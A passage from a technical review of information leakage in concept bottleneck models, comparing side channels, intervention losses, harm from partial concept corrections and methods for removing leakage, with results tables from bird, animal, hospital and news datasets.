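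The example is artificial, because an encoder that could detect the glare would normally correct its own score. But the side channel gets feedback only from the answer, so ordinary joint training doesn't stop it from learning to compensate for the encoder's mistakes.

One remedy is to update the side channel too. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) model the concepts and the unnamed variables jointly as a multivariate normal distribution, whose covariances the model predicts for each image. When a user corrects a concept, the model also shifts the unnamed variables that tend to vary with it. They point out that this works only as well as the learned covariances. If the model has learned no covariance between a concept and an unnamed variable, correcting the concept leaves that variable unchanged.

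### The argument for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga defended leakage in a 2026 ICML position paper. He argues that real concept sets are incomplete, so the input X carries information about the label Y that the concepts C don't (I(Y;X|C) > 0). He doesn't expect label-free methods to change this, because models built with them usually still have lower accuracy than ordinary networks. Restricting a model to the true concepts therefore lowers its accuracy, and participants in the user studies he cites valued accuracy over interpretability. He concludes that a useful model needs some leakage.

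Missing concepts reduce accuracy by different amounts on different datasets. Marcou and colleagues kept 22 of the 112 bird concepts, and 9 of the 85 concepts in a set of photographs of 50 kinds of animal. The table gives accuracy in percent before correction.

| Model | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on true concepts | 84.9 | 76.2 |
| Hard CBM | 47.9 | 68.2 |
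| Concept embedding model | 64.8 | 91.9 |
| Marcou and colleagues' model | 68.2 | 91.8 |
| Ordinary network | 64.8 | 92.5 |

The animal results support the premise, since a linear classifier given nine true concepts reached 76.2 percent accuracy and the models with extra capacity did about 16 points better. The bird results support it less well. The 22 true concepts gave 84.9 percent, more than any of the models reached from the photographs, so most of the hard CBM's shortfall comes from misrecognized concepts rather than missing ones. Some of those mistakes may be unavoidable, since the photographs don't show every attribute. Extra variables can compensate for both missing and misrecognized concepts, so we can't tell from a gain in accuracy which problem they addressed.

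The next step in the argument is to say which leakage is harmless. Espinosa Zarlenga splits each concept's representation into a part C̄ᵢ, which a correction changes, and a leftover part Rᵢ, which it leaves alone. R stands for all the leftover parts together. In a model with a side channel, the side channel is the leftover part. He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions:

Sufficiency: I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C)

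Localization: I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ)

C₋ᵢ means all the true concepts except concept i, and Ĉ₋ᵢ means the representations of all the concepts except i. Sufficiency requires the leftover part to contain all the information about the answer that the image adds to the true concepts. Localization requires the part that a correction changes to provide as much information about the answer as the true concept does, so that the model doesn't keep a second copy of the concept where a user can't change it.

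Suppose the driving model recognizes obstacles and wet roads perfectly, and its side channel carries only the slope. The side channel supplies the missing 0.25 bits about braking, so the model meets the sufficiency condition. The model is always right, and corrections cannot harm it, but it meets the localization condition only roughly. The obstacle score contributes 0.75 bits given the slope and the wetness, whereas the true concept contributes 0.66 bits given the wetness alone. The figures differ because the slope affects how much an obstacle matters. The definition sets no limit on how far apart the two quantities may be.

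### Training on corrected concepts

The last step is a training method. Espinosa Zarlenga adds an intervention loss, which is the error in the answer after someone has corrected every concept:

L_int = E[L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)]

The term g(x | C := c) is the concept layer with every predicted concept replaced by its true value and the leftover part unchanged. In a model with no leftover part, the label loss computed from this layer is the loss that independent training uses for the label predictor.

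His proof that this loss produces sufficiency is short. If the label predictor is flexible enough, the lowest loss it can reach is the uncertainty that remains about the answer given its inputs. After full correction, those inputs are the true concepts and the leftover part, so the lowest loss is

H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C)

The data fix H(Y|C), so training can lower this limit only by raising I(Y;R|C), which cannot exceed I(Y;X|C). When the two are equal, the model meets the sufficiency condition.

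The proof assumes that corrections don't change the leftover part, and it doesn't show that the named concepts will affect the answer. If the side channel carries the finished answer, the model is right before and after correction, so the intervention loss is zero and the sufficiency condition holds, even if the label predictor uses none of the named concepts. Only localization rules this out, and Espinosa Zarlenga says localization is hard to train for directly.

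He expects localization to arise anyway, because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions before complicated ones. The label predictor receives the corrected concepts during training, and using them is simpler than learning to recognize the same concepts again and storing them in the side channel. He calls this a hypothesis. As evidence, he trained an ordinary network with the intervention loss but no concept loss, "correcting" 22 of its internal units as if they were concepts. The units came to predict their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 80.8 percent, and corrections improved the network's answers. This shows that the loss can move concept information into chosen units, but not that none remains elsewhere.

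### Birds with 22 concepts and 500 unnamed activations

The main experiment used the same reduction to 22 bird concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga gave a CBM a side channel of 500 unnamed activations and trained it with the intervention loss. The minimal-leakage model used for comparison was an independently trained CBM with no side channel. Both models had linear label predictors.

| Measure | Independent CBM | CBM with 500 unnamed activations |
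|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept AUC | 93.9% | 93.7% |
| Overlap of the five largest weights with an independent CBM | 4.45 | 4.31 |

The overlap is the number of the five largest weights for each species that belong to the same concepts in two models. Two independent CBMs that started training from different random weights had an overlap of 4.45. Without the intervention loss, the model with 500 activations had an overlap of only 2.01.

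Corrections also worked, and after enough of them the model with the side channel was more accurate than the independent CBM with all 22 concepts corrected. Without the intervention loss, the same design barely responded to corrections. Marcou and colleagues found the same pattern in their model. With 500 unnamed variables and no intervention loss, its accuracy stayed almost flat as they corrected more concepts. Adding the loss made it respond about as strongly as a version with 20 unnamed variables. Havasi and colleagues had reported effective corrections in 2022 with a binary side channel.

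The results were less favorable for models that keep leaked information in the concept scores. On the animal photographs with nine concepts, when Espinosa Zarlenga used the intervention loss, his jointly trained soft CBMs started out more accurate than independent ones. They lost accuracy as he corrected concepts, because the true values overwrote the information that had given them their lead. His claim that leakage and correction are compatible is therefore strongest for models that store the extra information where corrections don't overwrite it.

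### What the five largest weights can show

Espinosa Zarlenga takes the overlap of 4.31 as a strong indication that the leaking model uses its concepts much as the independent CBM does. Chance could not explain this overlap, since five weights picked at random from the leaking model's 522 inputs would share only about 0.05 concepts, on average, with five from the other model's 22. So the two label predictors do give the most weight to the same concepts for each species.

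But the five largest weights are a poor measure of how much of a decision comes from the concepts. Suppose that all inputs lie between 0 and 1 and that, for one species, the five largest weights are 2.0 each and all belong to concepts, while the 500 unnamed activations have weights of 0.1. Raising the five concepts from 0 to 1 adds 10 to the species' score, while raising all 500 activations adds 50. The overlap with an independent CBM could be 5 out of 5 even though the side channel can change the score five times as much as those concepts. The real activations have no fixed range, so even those with small weights could have a larger effect than in this example.

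The other figures suggest the side channel has a large influence. The two models recognize the 22 concepts about equally well, so most of the 26-point difference in species accuracy probably comes from the unnamed activations. The intervention loss may also produce the overlap almost by design, because it trains the label predictor on true concepts, as independent training does.

A more direct test is to take the side channel away and see which decisions change. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, do this with the Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS). They compare the model's normal answer, y_x, with the answer ȳ_x that it gives when the side channel no longer depends on the image, for example because they have averaged over its values in the training data. The score is the share of images for which the two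 agree:

SIS = P(y_x = ȳ_x)

In the glare example it is 95 percent, because the flag changes the decision in 50 scenes out of 1,000. (Debot and Marra illustrate the sampling error with a score of 60 percent on 1,000 images and give a 95 percent confidence interval of 58 to 62. The inequality they use gives about 56 to 64.)

Models they trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on adding two handwritten digits, where the true concepts are enough to give the answer. They also inspected a linear label predictor that judged from photographs whether celebrities were young, looking at the ten largest weights and the total weight on each side. Many of the largest weights belonged to the side channel. When they added a training penalty for relying on the side channel, weight moved to named concepts such as gray hair, and accuracy fell only from 84.9 to 84.8 percent. They warn that a model can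 respond well to corrections while its side channel still carries a lot of information about the answer.

Another check uses both true and false concept values. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) compares how much accuracy a model gains from the true values with how much it loses from the false ones, because a model that bypasses its concepts should react little to either. This measures how much the model responds to its concepts, and the paper cautions that it does not directly measure leakage.

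### Harm from full and partial corrections

The reply to the defense of leakage came in October 2026, and Espinosa Zarlenga is one of its five authors. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, point out that a model may have hundreds of concepts and that a user will usually correct only a few. They define intervention harm as

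η(S) = R_S − R_∅

where R_S is the average error in the answer after someone has corrected the concepts in the set S, and R_∅ is the average error with no corrections. A correction is harmful if η(S) is above zero. They call the harm endpoint harm if S contains every concept and partial harm otherwise.

Their Theorem 1 states that a model can come as close as you like to meeting both of Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions and still suffer any amount of harm. In symbols, for every ε > 0 and every M > 0 there is a case with

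Δ_S < ε, Δ_L = 0 and η(all concepts) > M

where Δ_S and Δ_L are the differences between the two sides of the sufficiency and localization conditions.

The proof constructs such a case. Let C be a named concept and U a missing one, both fair coin tosses. The answer is Y = C + bU, where b > 1. The encoder outputs a score Ĉ that differs from C with probability p. The side channel Z is 1 if Ĉ and U differ and 0 if they match, so U can be recovered only by comparing Z with Ĉ. The label predictor takes U to be 1 if Z and Ĉ differ and 0 if they match, then computes Ĉ + bU.

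Suppose b = 10, C = 1, U = 0 and the encoder outputs a score of 0. The side channel is 0 because the score and U match. The model recovers U correctly and outputs 0, but the right answer is 1. If a user then corrects the score to 1, the score and the side channel differ, so the model computes U as 1 and outputs 11, which increases the error from 1 to 10.

Averaged over all cases, the squared error rises from p to b²p, so the harm is (b² − 1)p. With p at 5 percent, the error rises from 0.05 to 5. Localization holds exactly. The sufficiency gap equals the entropy of the encoder's errors, which is 0.29 bits here, compared with the 1 bit carried by the missing concept. Sufficiency is therefore not closely approximated, but the gap shrinks as errors become rarer, and a larger b can keep the harm high. With p = 0.0008 and b = 36, the gap is below 0.01 bits and the harm is still about 1.

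The claim of "any amount of harm" depends on squared error, which has no upper limit. The loss in accuracy is limited when a single concept is passed on as 0 or 1. Correcting the concept then changes the model's input only where the encoder was wrong, so accuracy can fall by no more than the encoder's error rate. The glare example reaches that limit while meeting both conditions exactly, so even exact sufficiency and localization do not make corrections safe. Sufficiency holds because the true concept determines whether to brake, which makes both sides of the condition zero. Localization holds because the true concept carries 1 bit about braking, and so does the score once the flag is known.

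Espinosa Zarlenga had already conceded part of this in his position paper, where he wrote that no property of the concept representations can by itself make a model respond well to corrections, because the label predictor matters too. The label predictor in the theorem recovers U correctly from uncorrected scores but gets it wrong after a correction. The intervention loss would penalize that error, and training could remove it by storing U directly in the side channel. The theorem therefore shows that the two conditions don't guarantee safe corrections, but it leaves open how well the training method works.

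Partial corrections cause a separate problem, even without leakage. Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. The first is present and the second is not, but the encoder predicts the reverse. The answer is still correctly "yes". If a user corrects only the first concept, both appear to be present and the answer becomes "no". Correcting the second restores "yes". The intervention loss is measured only after both corrections, so it misses the error after the first.

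### Experiments on partial correction

Verghese and colleagues first tested artificial data with five named concepts and between 2 and 15 missing ones, varying how much the answer depended on the missing ones. They trained 10,500 linear models with side channels and checked all 32 sets of corrections and all 120 correction orders. Without the intervention loss or the new loss described below, 84 percent of the orders passed through a harmful state. When the answer depended more on the missing concepts, full correction did more harm and a larger share of orders were harmful, but the largest harm from partial correction did not change. The intervention loss made full correction beneficial on average, but partial correction still did some harm.

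The second experiment used bird photographs and 80 sets of 50 concepts drawn from the dataset's 312. Each model also had 32 unnamed activations. Because 50 concepts allow about 10¹⁵ sets of corrections, the experiment used a sample of 512 random correction orders. Without an intervention loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. With the intervention loss, it lowered the average loss by 0.0019, but 91.2 percent of the orders still passed through a harmful state.

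To deal with this, they added a monotonic loss, which penalizes any single correction that makes the answer worse:

L_mono = E[max(0, ℓ(S ∪ {i}) − ℓ(S))]

Here ℓ(S) is the error on one example after someone has corrected the concepts in S, and i is the next concept to correct. Trying every step is impossible with 50 concepts, so for each training batch they sampled five steps at random, from the first correction to the last. They also blocked this loss from changing the concept scores, so training could reduce it only by adjusting the side channel and the label predictor. The table compares the bird models.

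| Training | Largest partial harm | Orders with a harmful state | Species accuracy | Concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention loss | 0.0054 | 91.2% | 78.2% | 0.156 |
| Intervention and monotonic losses | 0.0004 | 51.4% | 78.1% | 0.146 |

Concept error, the mean squared error of the concept scores, was 0.141 without either loss, so both kinds of training made the scores somewhat less accurate. Species accuracy barely changed. In the artificial experiment, the monotonic loss reduced the largest partial harm by up to 99.7 percent when combined with the intervention loss, but on its own it was less effective against endpoint harm.

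On birds, the share of harmful orders makes the problem look worse than it was, because an order counts as harmful if the average loss rises by more than 0.00000001 at any intermediate point. The largest partial harm with the intervention loss, 0.0054, is equivalent to the probability of the right species falling from 50 to about 49.7 percent. But these losses are averages over all the test photographs, so a correction that helps most birds slightly and makes the prediction much worse for a few could count as safe. A low average harm therefore doesn't show that a doctor can safely correct a concept for a particular patient.

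The monotonic loss applies to each example separately, so in the case of the two swapped concepts it penalizes the label predictor for answering "no" when both concepts appear to be present, although that is the correct rule. Verghese and colleagues acknowledge that some intermediate states may be implausible and suggest sampling plausible ones more often. They also sampled corrections at random, whereas real users would probably choose which concepts to check.

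### Which claims hold up

The evidence supports Espinosa Zarlenga's main claim that a model can leak and still improve when someone corrects its concepts, provided that the extra information remains after the correction and the label predictor has learned from corrected concepts. Verghese and colleagues do not dispute this, and all their models have side channels. But the evidence is narrow, because much of it comes from one set of bird photographs and Espinosa Zarlenga is an author of all three 2026 papers behind it.

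His claim that the case against leakage is often unfalsifiable is weaker. He argues that nobody can test whether leakage makes a model less interpretable without first defining interpretability, and that the usual measures do not show a loss. But Debot and Marra offer a testable definition, based on whether the model's answers stay the same without the unnamed information, and the weight overlap does not measure this.

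He also argues that when concepts are missing, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. This confuses explaining why the right answer is right with explaining why the model made its prediction. The concepts in a hard CBM without a side channel may not explain why the right answer is right, but they do determine the model's prediction. A reader who knows them and the label predictor can work out exactly what the model will do, and a proof about the model's behavior would need this property. A model with benign leakage gives it up in exchange for accuracy.

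Verghese and colleagues have shown that the two conditions do not guarantee that a model is safe to correct, and that training on full corrections leaves some harm from partial ones. They have not shown that this harm is large in practice or that leakage is its only cause. Their harm measure also can't show whether a model uses its concepts, because if the label predictor ignores them, correcting them changes nothing and the harm is zero. Anyone reporting low harm should therefore also report how much accuracy the corrections add.

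## Methods for removing leakage and what each one guarantees

The intervention and monotonic losses train a model to handle corrections but leave its leaked information in place. Other methods try to remove that information or move it somewhere a user can see it. Some rule out certain kinds of leakage through the model's design, whatever the data. Others add a training penalty that usually lowers leakage but guarantees nothing about a particular model. When concepts are missing, any accuracy above what the true concepts allow has to come from information outside the concept list, so any method that removes all of that information also removes the extra accuracy.

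### Rounding the scores

When a model rounds each score to 0 or 1, the label predictor can no longer tell 0.85 from 0.95. If the encoder also gets the concept right every time, the rounded score equals the true concept and nothing can leak. Extra information can travel only in the encoder's mistakes, which limits how much there can be. For a concept that the encoder gets wrong in a share ε of cases,

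I(Y;Ĉ|C) ≤ −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

An error rate of 3 percent allows at most 0.19 bits of leakage per concept. This limit is loose for long lists of concepts, because 112 bird attributes at 3 percent each allow up to 22 bits, and identifying one of 200 species takes only 7.6 bits. Still, a model with rounded scores can leak only by making concept errors, while a soft model can leak even with perfect concept accuracy, as in the coin example.

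Researchers disagree about whether rounding is enough. Parisini and colleagues treat hard CBMs as free of leakage by construction, and Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues write in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) that rounding prevents leakage completely. Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that leakage may always be a problem, whatever form the scores take. Their evidence is the test with random concepts, in which a model given enough meaningless zeros and ones could predict whether a digit was odd or even.

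The disagreement mostly disappears once we look at what the label predictor learned from, which in the random-concept test seems to be the concepts' true values. A random cut through the space of images may put most of the 1s on one side and most of the 6s on the other, so the side an image falls on gives some information about its digit. Ten cuts can divide the images into as many as 1,024 groups. The result therefore shows a risk of long concept lists rather than leakage, because their true values can describe an image well enough to support conclusions that none of the names suggest.

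Parisini and colleagues also trained the label predictors of their hard CBMs on true concepts, so those predictors could not learn to use an encoder's mistakes. A label predictor trained on the encoder's rounded outputs can learn this. In the classifier that tells cats from dogs by "fur" and "tail", for example, joint training might lead the encoder to output 0 for "tail" on every dog. The label predictor could then learn that a missing tail means a dog and get every answer right. Concept accuracy for "tail" would fall to 50 percent, so anyone who checked it would notice. The same information would be much harder to spot if it were spread thinly over a hundred concepts.

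*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* compares joint and independent training of hard models on the bird data. The Oracle Impurity Score (OIS) was 4.31 with joint training and 3.77 with independent training, but each figure varied by almost 0.6 between runs, and OIS cannot detect leakage about the answer. There is a good theoretical reason to train the label predictor on true concepts, but this experiment doesn't show how much it helps in practice.

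Rounding also discards the encoder's doubt, and it does nothing for a score that stands for the wrong concept altogether.

### Sampling concept lists and predicting them in order

Havasi and colleagues wanted to keep the encoder's uncertainty without letting the label predictor learn from it. Their hard model uses the encoder's probabilities to sample 200 lists of zeros and ones, with one value per concept, then runs the label predictor on each list and averages the predictions. A concept with a score of 0.7 becomes a 1 in about 70 percent of the lists. The label predictor is trained only on true concept values and receives only zeros and ones.

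This guarantee is slightly weaker than strict rounding, because the averaged answer still depends on the graded scores. In the foggy road example, the car should slow down if there is an obstacle or fog, and the obstacle score is 0.95 or 0.05 on clear images and 0.8 or 0.2 on foggy ones. A label predictor trained on the true concept outputs 1 for an obstacle and one half for no obstacle. Averaged over samples, the probability of slowing is 0.975 or 0.525 on clear images and 0.9 or 0.6 on foggy ones. With a cut-off of one half, the car always slows and is right 75 percent of the time, which is the best the true concept allows. But if an engineer tunes the cut-off to 0.55, the car drives on only when there is no fog and the road seems empty, and accuracy rises to 97.5 percent because information about fog leaks through the obstacle score again. Strict rounding prevents this, because 0.05 and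 0.2 both become 0.

Havasi and colleagues also switched to an autoregressive encoder, which predicts the concepts in order and bases each prediction on the earlier ones. When separate predictions give "fur" and "scales" a probability of 0.5 each, a quarter of the sampled lists contain both. With the autoregressive encoder, if a sampled list has fur, the probability of scales falls to zero.

Corrections need an extra step, because a user may correct a concept that comes late in the order. The model weights each sampled list by the probability the encoder assigns to the corrected value. If the user says the animal has scales, the lists with fur get a weight of zero, so the correction also changes the earlier concept.

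They tested these models on the birds and on the hospital records of 17,289 patients. The hospital task was to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs, such as 3 for severely low blood pressure. Its 22 concepts named the abnormalities. Both concept sets were complete. In the table, "all concepts" is the percentage of cases in which the model got every concept right.

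| Model | Hospital, all concepts | Hospital, answer | Birds, all concepts | Birds, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7 | 45.9 | 48.1 | 72.8 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6 | 48.0 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| Hard | 38.7 | 46.6 | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0 | 48.5 | 81.4 | 81.7 |

The autoregressive model came within one point of the best soft model on the bird data and beat it on the hospital data. Corrections improved its answers more than any other model's, but quickly made the sequential and joint soft models worse.

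Some of the gain on the bird data is unrelated to leakage. The soft independent encoder and the hard encoder minimize the same concept loss, so their concept accuracy should be about the same. That holds on the hospital data, but on birds the hard encoder is 20 points ahead. Havasi and colleagues trained the hard model for 150 passes through the data and the soft models for 60, which probably explains much of the difference. They also gave the hard models a small neural network as label predictor and the soft models a linear one. Comparing the hard and autoregressive models is fairer, though the autoregressive model trained for 200 passes and took longer per pass (83 seconds against 51 on birds, and 173 against 27 on the hospital data).

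### A declared side channel

When concepts are missing, no encoder can make a hard model as accurate as a leaking one. Havasi and colleagues therefore added unnamed yes-or-no variables, 20 for the hospital data and 100 for the bird data, and trained them only on the answer. With part of the concept list removed, this side-channel model was about as accurate as a soft joint model.

The side channel can also be switched off. A small network learns to predict the unnamed variables from the named concepts alone, and the model uses those predictions instead of the values computed from the image. With this replacement, accuracy fell to that of a hard model with no side channel, which suggests that the unnamed variables held roughly the information the soft model had been leaking.

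The switch also provides an estimate of the completeness score, which would otherwise require knowing how much the image reveals:

completeness ≈ (H(Y) − loss with the side channel off) / (H(Y) − loss with it on)

Both losses are average errors in bits. In the driving example with a missing slope, a perfect model would have a loss of 0.25 with the side channel off and 0 with it on, which gives 0.74 as before. The estimate depends on how well the side channel has learned. If it had not learned the slope, both losses would be 0.25 and the score would be 1. A low score is therefore good evidence that concepts are missing, but a high score is weak evidence that none are.

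A declared side channel is more transparent than leakage because users can see from the design that decisions do not rest on the named concepts alone, and they can measure what the channel adds. Leaked information is part of the named concepts' scores, so it cannot be removed without changing them. But a side channel of a hundred yes-or-no variables can hold far more than the 7.6 bits needed to identify a species, so the design does not prevent it from carrying the entire answer. Havasi and colleagues found that corrections still worked, though their effect on birds was slightly smaller when the model had only one or two groups of concepts. This may not hold for other models, and the glare example shows that a side channel can also make corrections harmful.

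Adding a side channel doesn't remove leakage from the named scores either. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* tests CT-CBM, which trains with a side channel and then removes it. On news articles, its concept-task leakage (CTL) was 0.377, compared with 0.388 for a label-free model and 0.027 for an independently trained one. Havasi and colleagues avoid this problem by using hard (binary) named concepts.

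### Restricting which concepts can affect which answers

Another approach limits the paths that leaked information can take. Kalampalikis and colleagues have the designer draw a graph of permitted connections, and they remove all other connections from the network. For clothing photographs, the concept "Tops" connects only to the classes "T-Shirt", "Pullover" and "Shirt". In the test with odd and even digits, a designer would presumably leave "is a 4" unconnected when the data contain no 4s, so its score could not affect the prediction.

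Kalampalikis and colleagues say that this structure reduces leakage by design, without hard concepts. The guarantee covers only the connections that the graph leaves out. "Tops" is true of all three classes, so its true value does not distinguish a T-shirt from a pullover, but soft scores of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 could separate the classes through connections that the graph allows.

For models that use concept names from a language model, Wang and Paschke use a tree to limit which concepts can affect each class. They group classes with similar average CLIP embeddings, so cats and dogs might share one branch and cars and trucks another, and give every fork its own short list of concepts. The probability of a class depends on the product of the branch probabilities leading to it, so branch probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 give a product of 0.72. Concepts at forks off that path cannot change this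 product, so a name like "side doors" could not help separate cats from dogs if it belonged to the fork for vehicles.

These trees reportedly match the accuracy of ordinary label-free CBMs and leak less. At each fork, however, the scores are still unrounded similarities computed from the whole embedding, and the method selects concepts by how well they separate the classes. The tree reduces the number of scores that can leak into a decision, but it doesn't make any score measure the concept it is named after.

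### Penalizing extra information

Almudévar and colleagues argue that training should punish a score for carrying anything besides its concept. In their version, the encoder aims for a score of 3 when a concept is present and −3 when it is absent, and the model adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The penalty for each concept is

(s_j − t_j)²/2

where s_j is the score before the noise and t_j is the target. If every score hits its target, then all images with the same concepts produce the same distribution of scores, and nothing else about the image can get through. This holds for the whole list as well as for single scores, because the noise is independent for each concept. It would therefore also catch the two scores that reveal the answer only together, in the example with the sun on the left.

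The average penalty, summed over the concepts, is an upper limit on the extra information in all the scores, in units of about 1.44 bits. If the average squared distance from the target is 0.02, each concept can carry at most 0.014 extra bits, and 112 concepts together at most 1.6. Anyone with labeled test images can calculate this limit. It is tight only when the encoder is nearly always right, because a single score on the wrong side, 6 away from its target, adds 26 bits to the penalty for that image. The limit also holds only if the noise stays on when the model is used, because without it a label predictor could distinguish a score of 2.99 from one of 3.01.

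The table compares an ordinary CBM with one trained under the strongest penalty. All figures are percentages. Extra information is the percentage by which the scores reduced uncertainty about features outside the concept list.

| Dataset | Extra information, ordinary | Extra information, penalized | Answer accuracy, ordinary | Answer accuracy, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
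| Shapes3D | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| Birds | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| Animals | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

The hard autoregressive model reached only 24.2 percent on MPI3D and 29.7 percent on Shapes3D. The concepts probably don't support much more than that, so about three quarters of the ordinary model's accuracy was leakage, which would explain the 75-point loss on MPI3D. The penalty hardly worked on CIFAR-10, where the encoder got only about 85 percent of the concepts right. An encoder that can't detect whether a concept is present can't put the score on the right target. Almudévar and colleagues say that removing leakage completely remains difficult on more varied data.

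A weaker penalty can also be misleading. On Shapes3D, the mildest setting cut the extra information from 18.1 to 2.5 percent, but accuracy stayed at 100 percent. The measure tracked floor and wall color, so the scores could still carry the object's shape, which was the answer.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* uses a related penalty on I(X;C), the total information that the scores carry about the image. This penalty is less selective, because it applies equally to information about the named concept and information about anything else, and only the ordinary concept loss favors the concept. In soft joint models on birds, the penalty lowered OIS from 4.69 to about 2.0 and raised species accuracy from 70.8 to 72.7 percent. With the most useful half of the concepts removed, it lowered OIS only from 16.3 to 13.2.

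The penalty may not have worked for the stated reason. In some comparisons, the scores of ordinary CBMs carried less information about the image than those of the penalized models. The researchers suggest that ordinary models compress too much and discard useful features, but then the penalty can't have reduced impurity by lowering the total information.

### A loss based on the leakage score

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* adds a leakage score directly to the training loss. The new term for each concept is the square of the quantity inside CTL:

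L_leak = ([I(ĉ_i;y) − I(c_i;y)] / H(y))²

Squaring it also penalizes a score that carries too little information about the answer. Training requires a penalty that changes smoothly with the scores, which counting scores in bins does not provide. The researchers instead place a small bell curve on each example's score and add up the curves to get a smooth estimate of how the scores are distributed overall and within each class.

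On news articles from four sections, the loss cut average concept-task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell only from 98.2 to 98.0 percent. Interconcept leakage also fell, although the loss does not target it. Early in training, the score for "athletic performance" differed among articles about food, music and technology, where it should have been about equally low. By the end, the score's distributions for the three topics were nearly the same.

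The same study also replaced the linear label predictor with a Kolmogorov–Arnold layer, which passes each score through its own learned curve before adding the results. This reduced leakage from 0.208 to 0.145 and halved the concept error. The result fits the finding that an overly simple label predictor causes leakage, but the layer would not help with yes-or-no concepts, because a curve that receives only 0 or 1 has just two outputs, which a weight and a constant can also produce.

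The leakage loss misses the same kinds of leakage as CTL, including information that two scores hold only in combination. It also only pushes the model's scores to carry as much information about the answer as the concept labels do. On the news data, those labels came from image-text and text-similarity models, whose similarities can already carry far more than the concept. On birds, with the larger of two networks, the full method leaked more than independent training (0.045 versus 0.025) but was 13 points more accurate.

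### Dropout, decorrelation and rejecting unfamiliar inputs

Lockhart and colleagues tried to recover the encoder's uncertainty with Monte-Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training. The Monte-Carlo version keeps doing this after training, runs the network many times on each input and averages the results. To test how much information the scores held, they predicted each answer from the three training examples with the most similar scores. The table gives accuracy in percent.

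| Test | Soft scores | Rounded scores | Dropout, average of soft scores | Dropout, average of rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept unrelated to the answer | 85.6 | 49.5 | 83.7 | 49.7 |
| Odd or even digits, no 3s or 4s | 67.3 | 50.5 | 64.9 | 50.2 |
| Concept unclear for one of two answers | 99.7 | 51.9 | 99.3 | 95.2 |

Averaging soft scores barely reduced leakage, despite the paper's general claim that dropout gives soft scores without leaked information. Averaging rounded scores worked in the first two tests, probably because the runs nearly always agreed, so the average was close to 0 or 1. Lockhart and colleagues count the 95.2 percent in the last row as a success, since the model used its uncertainty about the concept to find the answer. But the true concept seems to give no information about the answer in that test, so the gain over 51.9 percent is leakage, as in the foggy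 road example. A method that passes on the encoder's uncertainty cannot guarantee that the uncertainty won't leak information.

Decorrelation gives even less protection. Concept whitening, a method from 2020, removes the correlations between a network's internal features and rotates them so that each named concept lines up with one feature. Mahinpei and colleagues tested it on images of the digits 1 to 6, where the task was to decide whether a digit was less than 4. They aligned two features with "is a 1" and "is a 2" and left the rest free. In the run they report, the features passed the method's own purity checks, but a small network could still predict from any single feature whether a digit was a 1 with more than 95 percent accuracy, and likewise for 2 and 3. Always answering "no" would be 83 percent accurate for each digit.

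One reason is that each feature was a grid of numbers, and the purity checks used a single summary value while the rest of the network received the whole grid. The other is that one variable can determine another even when the two are uncorrelated. If u is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and v = u², their correlation is zero, but u determines v. The label predictor's weights were also misleading, at 0.874 for the feature aligned with "is a 1" and 0.056 for the one aligned with "is a 2", although the two concepts matter equally.

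GlanceNets (2022) reject inputs unlike those on which they learned their concepts. This can stop a model that has learned only "is a 4" and "is a 5" from using those scores to classify other digits. It does not prevent leakage on inputs similar to the training data, such as foggy roads for a model trained partly in fog.

### Guarantees and costs compared

The table lists the methods roughly from the strongest guarantee to the weakest. The accuracy losses come from different experiments, so they show the scale of each loss but can't be used to rank the methods by accuracy.

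| Method | Guaranteed by construction | Only lower on average | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded scores, label predictor trained on true concepts | Only concept errors can carry extra information, and the label predictor cannot learn to use them | Chance patterns in the errors | About 3 points on birds with all concepts (with sampled lists), more when concepts are missing |
| Rounded scores, label predictor trained on the encoder's outputs | Only concept errors can carry extra information | Use of those errors | Little different from the method above on birds |
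| Hard concepts with a declared side channel | Extra variables are visible and can be switched off | Reliance on those variables | Almost none against a soft joint model |
| Fixed connections | Unconnected concepts cannot affect an answer | Leakage through permitted connections | None reported when the model has a side channel |
| Tree of concepts | Concepts off a class's path cannot change its probability | Leakage at each fork | None reported against ordinary label-free CBMs |
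| Penalty on each score's extra information | Nothing, unless the penalty reaches zero | Extra information, with a limit that testers can calculate | 2 to 4 points on photographs, 70 or more where the concepts say little about the answer |
| Penalty on total information | Nothing | Impurity scores | None, a gain of 2 points on birds |
| Leakage loss | Nothing | Concept-task and interconcept leakage | 0.2 points on news articles |
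| Dropout with rounded scores | Nothing | Leakage where the encoder is sure of the concept | Up to 49 points in artificial tests, all of it accuracy that came from leakage |
| Rejecting unfamiliar inputs | Nothing on familiar inputs | Leakage on unfamiliar inputs | No answer for rejected inputs |
| Concept whitening | No correlation between features on the training data | Nothing shown in the digit test | Not measured in the digit test |

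## Variables that stand for the wrong concept without leaking

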